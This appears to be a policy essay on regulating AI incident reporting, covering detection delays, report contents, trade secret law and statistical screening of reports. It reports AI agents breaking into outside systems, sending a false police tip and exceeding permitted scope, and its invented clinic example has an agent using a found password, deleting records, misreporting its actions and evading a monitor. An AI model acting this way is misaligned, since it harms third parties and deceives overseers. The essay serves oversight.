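The Philadelphia tip was in Anthropic's records from the night the model sent it. PJ Media quotes the company as saying that it found most of the cases by reviewing transcripts (records of what a model did in a test), starting in July. The review started with hacking tests, where internet access was meant to be off, and later widened to tests where Anthropic had deliberately left it on. Anthropic could have found the tip in July if the review had covered those tests from the start.

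The most direct remedy would be a law requiring developers to check the transcripts within a fixed time after any test in which a model could reach the internet. With a weekly review and a 72-hour reporting deadline, the longest wait in either case would have been about 10 days instead of more than 80, provided the review caught the event.

Reviews miss some events. If a developer reviews its transcripts every T days and each review has a probability p of catching a given event, detection takes T(1/p − 1/2) days on average. A monthly review that catches 80% of events would find them after about 22 days on average, and a weekly one after about five. Even an unreliable review is much better than none if it happens often.

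The formula optimistically assumes that each review gets a fresh chance to catch what the last one missed. Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three break-ins, SecurityWeek reported, but the scan left out a separate batch. Anthropic came across that batch in August while compiling material for METR. It contained a fourth break-in, from January, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got into another organisation's system. Repeating the original scan every week would not have found this break-in, because the scan did not cover those transcripts. A duty to review should therefore include keeping a complete list of the tests that need reviewing.

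The work seems manageable for large developers, since Anthropic has already scanned transcripts on this scale. Test transcripts also raise fewer privacy problems than customers' conversations. A smaller developer might need longer, or could review only the tests that gave a model access to live websites.

Developers can also learn of problems from outsiders. Hugging Face noticed its intruders before OpenAI did, and the October guidance recommends inbound reporting channels, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. An easy-to-find address for reports of strange behaviour by a company's agents would cost little and might save weeks. The guidance also suggests canaries, which are decoys placed where an agent has no reason to go, so that any contact raises an alarm. A canary would have been little use in Philadelphia, where the model misbehaved on an ordinary web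 page it was allowed to visit.

Outside testing companies can also delay reports, because they may see an event first and have no duty to tell the developer. Google's Gemini hacks and Anthropic's break-ins both happened in tests that involved outside partners. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reported that participants at a NIST workshop in May identified a need for stronger contract terms on incident notification. A developer could require its partners to pass on anything unusual within a day. Lawmakers could also treat the developer as knowing whatever its partners know, so that the reporting deadline starts as soon as any of them learns of an event.

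Running the reporting deadline from the event itself would penalise developers for failing to report things they did not know about. It would also discourage them from looking for old incidents, because the reports on any they found would already be late. It makes more sense to regulate detection separately, by requiring reviews and recording how long detection took.

### Reporting in stages

A developer needs time to find out why something happened, but the regulator and the affected party need to know quickly that it did. One report cannot meet both needs well. When OpenAI apologized to Australia, it in effect admitted that it had tried to write the final report first.

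Under the EU Code, a developer must send an initial report, an update at least every four weeks while the incident remains unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. For example, if a developer learns on 1 March that its model has caused a serious cybersecurity breach, the AI Office should receive the initial report by 6 March. If the developer reports on 6 March and resolves the incident on 10 May, updates are due by 3 April and 1 May, and the final report is due by 9 July.

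This arrangement is sensible, but a developer has some control over when an incident counts as resolved. It could delay an embarrassing final report by keeping the case open, though it would have to send further updates. A fixed deadline of perhaps six months, with extensions if the regulator agrees, would prevent such delays.

California requires only one report. A developer that learns more after filing "may file an amended report", but does not have to. If a developer reports that one agent escaped and later finds that 50 did, it can lawfully leave the state's record wrong. SB 53 also does not require a final analysis of causes. The federal guidance calls for root-cause analysis and after-action reports, according to Hoefer, but the company decides whether to send those to the government.

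The main argument against very early reports is that they will often be wrong. An apparent break-in may turn out to be a model using a public service in a strange way, and officials could waste time or alarm people. But developers can mark a first notice as provisional, and a false alarm in a confidential report does fairly little harm. Developers will also need some assurance that nobody will punish them for an honest early mistake, or they will wait until they are certain.

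Seventy-two hours seems about right for a first notice to the regulator, or 24 hours if the danger is continuing. The developer should notify affected parties at least as quickly, because they can change passwords, delete false records or take a service offline, which the regulator usually can't do for them. The developer may not know straight away who they are, but in Philadelphia the transcript included the name of the website.

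### What each report has to contain

The length of the deadline matters less if the report contains too little information to use. The table compares the four items in SB 53 with the longer list in the EU Code.

| Information | California, SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the event | Yes | Yes, start and end |
| Date of discovery | No | No separate item |
| Why the event is reportable | Yes | No separate item |
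| What happened | A "short and plain statement" | The chain of events |
| Which model | No | Yes |
| Whether it arose from internal use | Yes | No separate item |
| Harm, and who suffered it | No | Yes |
| Evidence of the model's role | No | Yes |
| What the developer has done or plans to do | No | Yes |
| What the developer recommends authorities do | No | Yes |
| Causes, including failed safeguards | No | Yes, though this can come after the initial report |
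| Related patterns, such as near misses | No | Yes, though this can come after the initial report |

New York and Illinois ask for little information in each report, and their requirements are much closer to California's than to the EU's. The Super Intelligence Force has asked for disclosure but has so far not published a form.

A California filing about something like the Medicare breach could consist of the date, the legal category, a sentence saying an agent had gained access to a foreign government's statistics portal, and a note that the company was using the model internally. An official could tell from this that something had gone wrong, but not whether it was still going on, whether the agent had taken anything, whether Australia knew, or whether another company's agents could do the same. A cooperative developer would include some of this information, but one that wanted to reveal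 as little as possible could leave it all out. The official would then have to ask for it, and the reporting section of SB 53 requires Cal OES to review reports but doesn't give it the power to demand more information.

More surprisingly, the required items do not include the date of discovery. Without it, Cal OES cannot tell from those items whether a developer met the 15-day deadline, which runs from discovery, or which companies take months to notice incidents. The Code has much the same gap, although a full chain of events might include the date. Adding one line to each form would fix this, and the discovery date is probably the most useful single field for measuring slow detection.

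The EU list would let an official understand most events fairly well, particularly because it includes inputs and failed safeguards among the causes. But it is too long for the first 72 hours. A staged form could put the urgent items first. The table shows what each stage might have contained in the Philadelphia case if such a duty had existed.

| Stage | What an official needs | What Anthropic could have reported |
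|---|---|---|
| First notice, by 1 October | The event, its date and the date of discovery; the model; whether the activity continues; who is affected and whether they know | Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false murder tip to Philadelphia police on 18 July. Anthropic found it on 28 September and has stopped the test process. The police do not know yet. |
| Update, two weeks later | Scale, similar events, the instructions and safeguards in place, and anything the first notice got wrong | The spam filter caught the tip. Other models filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department. Anthropic has told the police and the department. |
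| Final report | Causes, repairs, and whether other developers could have the same problem | The instructions ruled out logins and purchases but not form submissions. Anthropic has added a validation step and restricted some internet access during testing. |

The most useful line in the first notice would have been the one about the police. An official reading it on 1 October could have told Anthropic to call the police that day, six days before it did. The explanation of the cause would have been more useful to other developers, who could have checked whether their own test instructions had the same omission. SB 53 does not require either piece of information.

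Developers could meet several deadlines more easily if they could use one form for all of them. Participants at the NIST workshop asked for common formats for documenting and reporting incidents. They also noted that AI systems can behave differently under similar conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce later. The first report should therefore record the exact model version, instructions and tools, while the developer still has the evidence. The deadlines could still differ, because a developer could send the same first notice to California, New York and the AI Office by the earliest applicable deadline, then add what each requires as the investigation continues.

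## Protecting trade secrets without hiding safety information

More detailed reports are more likely to contain information valuable to competitors. The four items SB 53 requires reveal almost nothing of commercial value. Reports under the EU Code cover causes and failed safeguards, and an honest account of a cause may describe how the company trains its models. Developers therefore have a legitimate reason to keep parts of a good report secret. They also have an incentive to claim that embarrassing parts are trade secrets, and US law defines trade secrets broadly enough to make this tempting.

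### What counts as a trade secret

Almost any information can be a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because other people don't know it. According to *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025), an AI company's trade secrets could include model architecture, training data, system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model), research ideas and "knowledge of what does not work". Even the fact that a developer has achieved a particular capability might be a trade secret.

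AI companies rely heavily on trade secret protection. Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that copyright does not cover model weights, because they come from a mathematical process with no human author, and that patents do not cover abstract ideas such as a new algorithm. Much of the progress in AI comes from better data and accumulated know-how, which only trade secret law protects. Unlike patents and copyrights, trade secrets lose their protection once published. If an agency posts a company's training method online by mistake, the company cannot make it secret again.

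Filing a trade secret with a government agency does not by itself end its legal protection, as long as the agency keeps the filing confidential. But the company no longer controls who reads it. The agency may have to answer a public-records request, hackers may break in, or officials may later decide that the public should know. If the company marks nothing in the filing as secret, it may also find it harder to argue in court that it took reasonable steps to protect the information.

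Some of the secrets in a report may belong to other companies. Martinez (2025) notes that developers often license information from third parties under non-disclosure agreements, and that SB 53's right to redact applies only to published documents. A report to Cal OES about a test run by an outside laboratory could include the laboratory's secrets. Non-disclosure agreements commonly allow disclosures that the law requires, so the risk of breaching one is probably greater for voluntary reports, such as those to the federal centres. Developers could avoid this risk by writing an exception for safety reports into their contracts.

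### Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto

The US Constitution limits what a government can publish from a company's filings. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property for this purpose.

Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health, safety and environmental data in order to register its pesticides for sale. It objected when Congress let the agency disclose some of this data and use it in assessing competitors' applications. The U.S. Supreme Court gave a different answer depending on when Monsanto had submitted the data:

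- Before 22 October 1972, the pesticide law did not mention secrecy. Monsanto had no reasonable expectation of it, so disclosure would not be a taking.
- Between then and 30 September 1978, the law promised to protect data that companies had marked as trade secrets. Breaking that promise could be a taking, unless arbitration gave Monsanto fair compensation.
- After that, an amended law told companies in advance what the agency could disclose. A company that still chose to submit data, in return for permission to sell its product, could not expect more secrecy than the law offered.

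Even before 1972, federal officials who leaked trade secrets faced criminal penalties. The U.S. Supreme Court held that these penalties did not guarantee companies confidentiality, and that Monsanto could not reasonably have expected it before 1972 without an express promise.

A legislature therefore keeps most of its freedom to publish reports if it says what it may publish before companies file. California has done something closer to the opposite by exempting reports from public-records requests and creating a confidential reporting portal. If the state later decided to publish reports filed in 2026, a developer could compare its position to Monsanto's in the mid-1970s. California could reply that an exemption from records requests is not a promise never to publish, and that SB 53 lets officials pass reports on. The developer's case would be arguable but not strong, and much weaker for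 reports filed after the law had changed. This is a reason to settle the publication rules early.

Some lower courts have protected secrets that no government had promised to keep. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of cigarettes. Musser notes that the two judges in the majority disagreed about why, and that no other court has invalidated a whole statute for taking trade secrets without compensation. Hattingh concludes that if a government leaves an industry's secrets alone for long enough, that alone can create an expectation of secrecy. If so, AI laws that never question developers' secrecy claims could make stricter laws harder to pass later.

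The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has been more favorable to disclosure. Oregon required drug manufacturers to report price and cost information to a state agency, which could publish even trade secrets if the public interest required it. The trade association PhRMA challenged the law as a whole. In August 2025, the court rejected the claim that the law was a taking (*Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi*, 2025). A judge who dissented on free speech agreed that the takings claim failed, because Oregon's trade secret law had long included a public-interest exception and companies could not reasonably expect absolute protection.

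Oregon had not yet published any secrets, so the ruling does not settle what would happen if the state published a particular one. PhRMA (2026) then asked the Supreme Court to consider whether companies in "highly regulated" industries automatically lack a reasonable expectation of secrecy. Even if they do lack it, that might not help AI regulators much, because frontier AI has been specifically regulated for only a year or two.

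Musser advises regulators not to promise continued secrecy if they want to keep the option of publishing. This conflicts with the argument that developers write more candidly when their reports are confidential. A narrow promise would address both concerns better than a broad one or none. The law could state in advance which parts of a report the regulator may publish, which parts will stay confidential, and for how long.

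### Exemption 4 after Argus Leader

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from US federal agencies, so it applies to whatever developers voluntarily send to the centres at NIST and the NSA. Its Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, and also confidential commercial or financial information that an agency has obtained from somebody else, even if it is not a trade secret.

For decades, companies required to give the government information could generally keep it confidential only by showing that its release would probably cause them substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much money individual shops received through the food stamp programme. Lower courts ordered the release because they found the likely competitive harm too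 small. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. It left open whether the assurance is necessary.

After *Argus Leader*, a developer that wants a failure rate it reports to NIST withheld from the public would have to show that it normally keeps such figures private, but not that a rival could profit from knowing them. Its case would be safer if NIST had promised in writing to keep the figure private too. The wording of the federal centres' reporting form could therefore have a large effect on what is withheld. A form that promised to protect everything would make it easier to withhold the whole report than one that promised to protect only marked passages.

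The exemption still covers only commercial information. In 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington held, in a case about suppliers of execution drugs, that information is not commercial just because releasing it would have commercial consequences. A developer therefore could not rely on the exemption merely because customers might leave after reading about an escape. It would have a better argument for test results on a product it was preparing to sell. Agencies must also release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt part, so one secret paragraph does not justify withholding the whole report. Under a 2016 amendment, an agency can withhold information only if it foresees harm to a protected interest or another law forbids the release.

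### xAI's challenge in California

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is testing how far a state can go in requiring publication. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources and size of the datasets and whether they contain copyrighted material, and the law has no exception for trade secrets. xAI sued on 29 December 2025. In its complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), it called its datasets and how it uses them "valuable precisely because they are not public". It argued that the law takes its property, compels it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and is too vague.

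On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets but found that xAI had not identified its own specifically enough. The company argued that differences between developers' datasets matter to competition, but did not allege that its datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. The summaries that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published also counted against xAI. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) suggests that if California accepts those general summaries as sufficient, xAI will probably have to show why its own would reveal more.

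xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. The judges appeared sceptical of xAI and cited their recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. One of them, Danielle Forrest, also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, found no published decision as of 28 November. AB 2013 remains in force in the meantime. The appeal concerns only whether to block it temporarily, so the constitutional questions will probably outlast the ruling.

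xAI's case has limited direct bearing on confidential reports, because AB 2013 requires publication, which would destroy any secret in the summary, whereas SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential. If xAI won on the takings claim, California could still require confidential reports, and legislators might prefer them to publication. Hattingh (2026) concedes in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* that disclosure to regulators could meet some of the public interest in training data. A loss for xAI would not give California the right to publish developers' confidential filings, since Judge Bernal did not find that xAI had to reveal any secret.

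Judge Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win its free-speech claim, and Sokhansanj warns that xAI's reasoning would also call into question SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The safety frameworks that developers must publish are more at risk than their confidential reports. PPC Land reports that the judge distinguished a law that makes a company address the public directly from one that makes it report to a government.

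Regulators could also borrow the standard that xAI failed to meet. They could require a developer that wants to keep a line of an incident report secret to identify the trade secret and explain how a competitor would use it. General statements about competition in the AI industry would not be enough.

### The rules in AI laws

SB 53 has different secrecy rules for what a developer publishes and what it files. In published documents, a developer may redact only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. According to Kilpatrick Townsend (2025), the developer must also describe the character of each redaction, justify it, and keep the unredacted text for five years. For reports to Cal OES, the records exemption covers the entire text, including basic facts such as the date of an incident as well as technical details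 such as a training method.

According to the text on CounselStack, Cal OES must limit access to reports about a developer's internal use of models to staff with a specific need to know. The law does not set the same limit for incident reports, although these are at least as likely to describe a weakness that has not been fixed.

| Regime | Secrecy of reports to the authority | Secrecy in published documents | Check on developers' claims |
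|---|---|---|---|
| California | Entire report exempt from records requests | Necessary redactions, with a justification | No routine review |
| New York | General records law protects trade secrets, and commercial information whose release would cause substantial competitive injury, in addition to anything the RAISE Act exempts | Trade secrets exempt | In the 2025 bill, two state bodies could ask for the unredacted safety protocol |
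| Illinois | General records law protects information that a company has claimed as confidential and whose release would cause competitive harm, in addition to anything SB 315 exempts | In a 2025 draft, redactions with a justification | Third-party auditors |
| EU | Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets | Access law protects commercial interests unless there is an overriding public interest | Officials and, on appeal, the EU courts |
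| US federal guidance | Exemption 4 | No publication required | Agency, then the courts |

The general records laws of New York and Illinois, like the federal test before *Argus Leader*, require a company relying on the protection for commercial information to point to competitive harm. Hattingh described the 2025 bills before legislators amended them, so the descriptions are a better guide to the available options than to the present law. The drafts in every state except California let the authorities ask to see an unredacted safety protocol, but none required them to ask or specified what they could do if they disagreed with a redaction.

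Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect confidential business information, including source code. They must also request only the data they strictly need, keep it secure, and delete it when they no longer need it. The duty of confidentiality does not apply where EU trade secret law permits disclosure, for instance to reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. The European approach gives regulators detailed information, including trade secrets, and restricts what they can do with it.

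### An example report, line by line

The following report is invented. It describes an AI agent that damaged a clinic's records during a developer's internal test.

| Line | What the report says | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | The agent deleted 340 appointments from a clinic's booking system. The clinic restored them from a backup within six hours. | Publishable, with the clinic's name only if it agrees |
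| Timeline | The deletion happened on 3 March. The developer discovered it on 9 March and told the clinic on 10 March. | Publishable |
| Behaviour | The agent lost access to its practice database, found the clinic's password in an old file and used it. It then reported that it had stayed in the practice system. | Publishable |
| Failure rate | In reruns, the agent used a password without permission in 31 of 400 runs. The previous model did so in four of 400. | Publishable |
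| Prompt | The full instructions run to 900 words and include an order to finish "by any route still open". | Order publishable; the rest confidential because secret |
| Training method | The developer had rewarded the model for carrying on after losing access. An annex gives the scoring formula. | First sentence publishable; formula confidential because secret |
| Architecture | The model keeps notes between tasks in a new kind of memory system, which an annex describes. | Confidential because secret |
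| Safeguard weakness | The monitor cannot read commands written in a particular encoding, which the report names. | Confidential because dangerous |
| Repair | The developer now blocks outside connections during this kind of test. | Publishable |

Five of the nine lines can be published in full and two in part. Readers of the public version would learn what happened, how often the model does it, and roughly why, but could not copy the model or get past its monitor.

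It is harder to decide what to disclose about the prompt and the training method. Kolt and colleagues would leave training methods out of an incident report altogether. That would be a mistake here, because the decision to reward persistence is probably the most useful thing in the report for other developers, who could check whether they reward their own models in the same way. Stating the decision in general terms gives away little, since rewarding a model for finishing its tasks is not a new idea. Disclosing the formula would do the developer more harm, because a rival could copy it.

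The architecture may not belong in the report. Nothing suggests that the memory system contributed to the deletion, and the agency cannot leak a description it never received. The regulator could ask for one later if similar incidents suggested that the memory system was involved.

The safeguard weakness and the scoring formula are both confidential, but they need different handling. A competitor with a similar monitor should hear about the encoding quickly so that it can fix its own monitor, but it has no claim to the formula. If the form has a single "confidential" box, officials may keep the warning from people who need it or disclose the formula along with it. Separate boxes for "secret" and "dangerous" would avoid this. The regulator also needs to know which other companies have the weakness before it publishes the line, because a repair at one company does not protect the others.

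### Whether a model's misbehaviour can be a trade secret

The developer in this example would probably object most to publishing the failure rate. Its best argument starts with the federal definition of a trade secret, which covers information that has economic value because it is unknown to others who could profit from its "disclosure or use". A rival could profit from disclosing the rate of 31 in 400 to the developer's customers, even if it never used the figure in its own laboratory.

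The figure may also help a rival's engineers. If unauthorised password use rose from 1% to about 8% after the developer began to reward persistence, a rival could avoid the same mistake without running the experiment itself. Hattingh says this kind of knowledge, of what does not work, could qualify as a trade secret. If the model is unreleased, even a description of its behaviour might reveal an ability that competitors did not know it had.

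The argument about customers would protect too much information. A food company's rivals could profit from news that its products were contaminated, but it would be odd to call the contamination a trade secret. If any fact that might drive customers away qualified, a company's worst failures would get the most protection. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026) write in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* that industries consistently resisted earlier disclosure rules for food, drugs and cars, sometimes by calling them an attack on trade secrets. Developers' claims that disclosure would expose trade secrets are therefore weak evidence that it would.

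The argument about engineers is better, but it mostly supports keeping the training formula secret. A rival who sees only a failure rate learns that something went wrong, but not which change caused it. In his 2026 article, Hattingh makes the related point that companies can more easily claim secrecy for specific instructions than for general information, because competitors need the instructions to copy a product. The public version of the example does reveal a general connection between rewarding persistence and misusing passwords. If that connection were new and valuable, the developer would have a reasonable claim to keep it from rivals, and the regulator would have to weigh that claim against the safety benefit of telling them.

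The harm and the model's behaviour are even harder to claim as trade secrets. The clinic knows that someone deleted its appointments, and it has not agreed to keep that secret. Hugging Face was likewise free to announce the July attack. Once a model is on sale, customers and outside researchers can also measure much of its behaviour. Developers voluntarily publish how often some behaviours occur, as OpenAI did for its models exceeding their permitted scope. Publishing one figure does not end the secrecy of another, but it makes it harder to argue that such figures are valuable only while secret.

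Companies can therefore rarely make a good case that facts about harmful behaviour are trade secrets, except when the facts come from tests of unreleased models. OpenAI could plausibly claim trade secrecy for the detailed results on GPT-6.1 Astra, because nobody outside the company had been able to use the model and the figures might show rivals what the company was working on. Exemption 4 might also cover results like these even if they are not trade secrets, so information that is exempt from a records request is not necessarily a trade secret.

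Some trade secrets are necessary for understanding a danger. Hattingh's example is a new safety test so simple that a rival could copy it from a one-sentence description. A developer could lawfully redact the whole test, and the public could then not judge whether it was any good. He proposes barring developers from redacting trade secrets that the public needs to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risk. Precedents include a California environmental law that excludes certain health and safety data from trade secret protection.

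Confidential reporting is a less drastic solution in many of these cases. The regulator can examine the secret test and publish its opinion without revealing the method. This works only if the regulator has the expertise to judge the test and the public has some reason to trust its judgement. If neither condition holds, Hattingh's exception is the better remedy.

### Preventing false claims of secrecy

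#### Penalties for officials who leak

Developers would be more willing to file reports if officials faced punishment for leaks. Under the federal Trade Secrets Act, an official who discloses a trade secret without authority can go to prison for up to a year and must lose their job. This should deter deliberate leaks to competitors, but it doesn't protect against hackers or make leaked information secret again.

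Penalties can also make officials too cautious. If officials risk prison for releasing too much but face no consequence for withholding safety information, their safest choice is to withhold any passage they are unsure about. Lawmakers could reduce this caution by punishing only deliberate or reckless leaks and by protecting officials who release a passage after proper review.

#### Justified redaction

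California's requirement to justify each redaction takes developers little effort to meet and probably discourages the most careless claims of secrecy. But Hattingh notes that the bills he examined, including California's, had no specific rules for what counts as a sufficient justification. A developer could write that a passage "describes a proprietary testing method", which may be true but doesn't help a reader judge whether the secrecy is necessary.

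A better form would ask whether each redacted passage is secret or dangerous, what someone could do with it, and when the reason for redacting it will end. The duty to keep the unredacted text for five years also helps, because investigators can compare the two versions later. Such investigations do happen, and California's Attorney General has subpoenaed OpenAI over its incidents. But they start only after somebody suspects a problem, and a successful redaction makes suspicion less likely.

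#### Expiry dates

Secrets lose value over time, and the pesticide law in the *Monsanto* case allowed for this. Its 1978 version gave companies ten years of exclusive use of their data on new active ingredients. Rivals could rely on other data within 15 years of its submission if they offered to pay. AI develops much faster than pesticide chemistry. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, followed GPT-6 Astra within months.

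Two years of confidentiality would probably be enough for most training methods and architectures, if developers could get an extension by showing that a particular secret was still valuable. Dangerous details should stay confidential for as long as they are dangerous. A weakness in a monitor might be safe to publish after a month, while instructions for enhancing a pathogen might never be. Under *Monsanto*, legislators should set these limits before developers file, because imposing them on existing reports would invite a claim that the state had broken its promise of confidentiality.

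#### Independent review

Hattingh also proposes that developers submit their redactions and reasons to the Attorney General, who could challenge them. The developer would have a hearing and could suggest another way to give the public the same information, and an updated document would then be published. An independent body could review the redactions instead of the Attorney General. The hearing has to come before publication because publishing a trade secret by mistake can't be undone.

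Oregon's drug-price law shows how such a review can fail. In *PhRMA v. Stolfi*, which the Ninth Circuit later reversed, the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon recorded that manufacturers had filed 1,112 reports by May 2020 and claimed trade secrets 4,865 times. The state had not disclosed any of the claimed information. By August, it had not made a final decision on any of the claims by PhRMA's members. The information stayed confidential while the state was deciding, so companies could keep it from the public without proving their claims.

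An AI regulator would have far fewer claims to review. If four large developers filed eight to 20 incident reports a month and made as many claims per report as Oregon's drug manufacturers, there would be about 35 to 90 claims a month. A few specialists could probably decide them, particularly as many would concern the same kinds of information. The law should still set a deadline, perhaps 60 days, after which the reviewer must release any passage if the developer has not given a specific reason for keeping it secret. Passages marked as dangerous should stay confidential until someone has read them, even after the deadline, so that a backlog does not lead to the release of an attack method.

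The reviewer should not work for the developer. Illinois requires third-party auditors, but Hattingh doubts that auditors chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to settle disputed claims, which need evidence and argument. A small public panel with a trade secret lawyer and an AI engineer would be better suited to settling them.

The panel will sometimes be wrong, and a developer may lose something valuable as a result. Musser recommends letting companies seek compensation through arbitration, as the pesticide law did. This would also make a court less likely to strike down the whole statute, as happened to a Massachusetts law that gave tobacco companies no way to claim compensation. The cost to the state should be modest if the panel releases only descriptions of harm and behaviour, because a developer would struggle to show that a rival had gained much from reading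 them.

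## Detecting trends in confidential reports

Regulators need to compare safety reports because most individual reports will prove very little. If an agent uses a password without permission, the cause may be a dangerous tendency in the model, careless instructions or an odd test environment, and a single report seldom shows which. Drug regulators have the same difficulty. A patient who develops liver failure after starting a new medicine may also drink heavily or take other medicines, so the reporting doctor usually can't tell whether the new medicine caused it. But if the same reaction keeps appearing with the same medicine, it is unlikely to be a coincidence.

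### The proportional reporting ratio

Drug regulators sort reports into pairs of one medicine and one reaction. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017), they should then calculate summary statistics for each pair at regular intervals and flag the pairs that pass a set threshold. Staff use the flags only to choose where to look first. They decide whether to read the flagged reports closely, and may then look for evidence from other sources.

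One widely used statistic is the *proportional reporting ratio*. In AI, it would be the share of one developer's reports that concern a particular behaviour, divided by the same share for all other developers combined. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Actions outside permitted scope | Everything else | All reports | Share outside scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 12 | 48 | 60 | 0.20 |
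| All other developers | 20 | 380 | 400 | 0.05 |

The ratio for Developer A is 0.20 / 0.05 = 4.

With so few reports, chance could account for some of the difference. The ratio's 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.1 to 7.8. One common rule, which *Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs* applies to medicines, requires at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2, a confidence interval entirely above 1, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the table differs from what equal shares would produce, and chance alone has a less than 5% probability of producing a value of 4 or more. Developer A has a chi-squared value of about 18 and also meets the other three conditions.

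A ratio of 4 shows that actions outside permitted scope make up four times as large a share of Developer A's reports as of everyone else's, but it does not show that Developer A's models exceed their scope four times as often. If the company had also filed 180 more reports about other problems, such as false statements to users, its share would drop to 12 in 240 and its ratio to 1, although its models would have exceeded their scope just as often. A company can therefore have a high ratio because it has fixed most of its other problems.

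The ratio also doesn't account for how much people use each product. *Disproportionality Analysis of the Five Most Widespread Neurological Effects of COVID-19 Vaccines* explains that, because the number of people exposed is unknown, this kind of analysis can suggest a link worth investigating but cannot measure the risk or establish a cause. The European Medicines Agency notes, however, that higher ratios tend to go with higher relative risks in epidemiological studies, which do count the people exposed. Nobody seems to have made this comparison for AI.

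In medicine, this sort of screening has a fairly good record. In a retrospective test, the European Medicines Agency applied the ratio to reports from September 2003 to March 2007 to see whether investigations could have begun earlier. The test covered 532 adverse reactions that had been added to the official information for 191 products. PharmTech's *EMA Database Aids Safety Monitoring*, describing what appears to be the same study, reports that screening could have detected safety issues earlier in about 54% of the cases that involved a clinically important reaction. That is a large benefit from a simple calculation, but screening would not have led to earlier detection in the remaining cases, and the agency recommended using it alongside other methods.

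### Counting reports over time

A regulator can also track whether one company's reports are becoming more frequent. Suppose it expects two reports a quarter about Developer A's models exceeding their scope, and seven arrive. To judge whether seven is surprising, analysts usually assume a *Poisson distribution*, which describes how many events occur in a period if they happen independently and at a constant average rate. With an average of λ, the probability of exactly k events is e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!. The chance of seven or more is 1 minus the total probability of zero to six events. For an average of two, this is about 0.5%, so the regulator would have good reason to investigate.

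But if customers and staff used the models twice as much that quarter, the regulator should have expected four reports. The chance of seven or more is then about 11%, which is unremarkable. Whether seven reports are a strong warning or ordinary variation therefore depends on a usage figure that none of the state incident reports has to include.

The independence assumption is also doubtful for AI, because one fault can produce many incidents. All copies of a model share the same weights, and developers often give thousands of agents the same instructions. The approximately 700 agents that joined the Hugging Face attack were exchanging messages at the time. Fernández Ashman and colleagues describe how falsified data fed into networked AI systems that control a power grid could cause outages to spread from one system to the next. Reports can also arrive together because of how developers find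 incidents, as when Anthropic found three break-ins within days while reviewing old transcripts.

Suppose that faults occur independently, about one every two quarters, and each produces four reports. The average is still two reports a quarter, but the regulator will receive seven or more whenever at least two faults occur in the same quarter, which happens in about 9% of quarters.

| Average reports a quarter | How they arise | Chance of seven or more |
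|---|---|---|
| 2 | Independently | 0.5% |
| 4 | Independently, after use has doubled | 11% |
| 2 | In groups of four, each from one fault | 9% |

A regulator that used the Poisson figure in the last case would think the result about 20 times less likely than it really was. To avoid this error, it could count faults instead of reports, or use a distribution that allows for clusters. Counting faults is better if the reports explain causes, because clusters are informative. If four reports come from one fault, one repair may prevent all four.

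Tracking more behaviours at more developers also produces more false alarms. A regulator that tracks 20 behaviours at each of five developers makes 100 comparisons a quarter. Even if each behaviour averages two reports a quarter at each developer and nothing has changed, the regulator should expect a count of seven or more about twice a year. The European Medicines Agency warns that thresholds set too low produce more signals than staff can investigate, while thresholds set too high delay or prevent the discovery of real hazards. An AI regulator can probably use low thresholds for now, because reading seven reports takes an afternoon and a delay could be harmful.

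### Few developers and short-lived versions

The drug statistics depend on a large and varied set of reports. The European Medicines Agency assumes that reports about other products cover a diverse selection of medicines, most of them unrelated to the reaction being studied. Frontier AI has only a few developers, and their models tend to share faults.

This ratio can hide a problem in two ways. First, one developer's bad record can make another look better. Suppose that 15 of the 20 scope reports from "all other developers" came from a single company, Developer B, which filed 50 reports in total. Without Developer B, the others would have five scope reports out of 350, and Developer A's ratio would be 14 instead of 4. Second, if scope reports make up the same share of every company's reports, every company's ratio will be 1, however serious the problem. Only a count over time, or somebody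 reading the reports, would reveal the problem.

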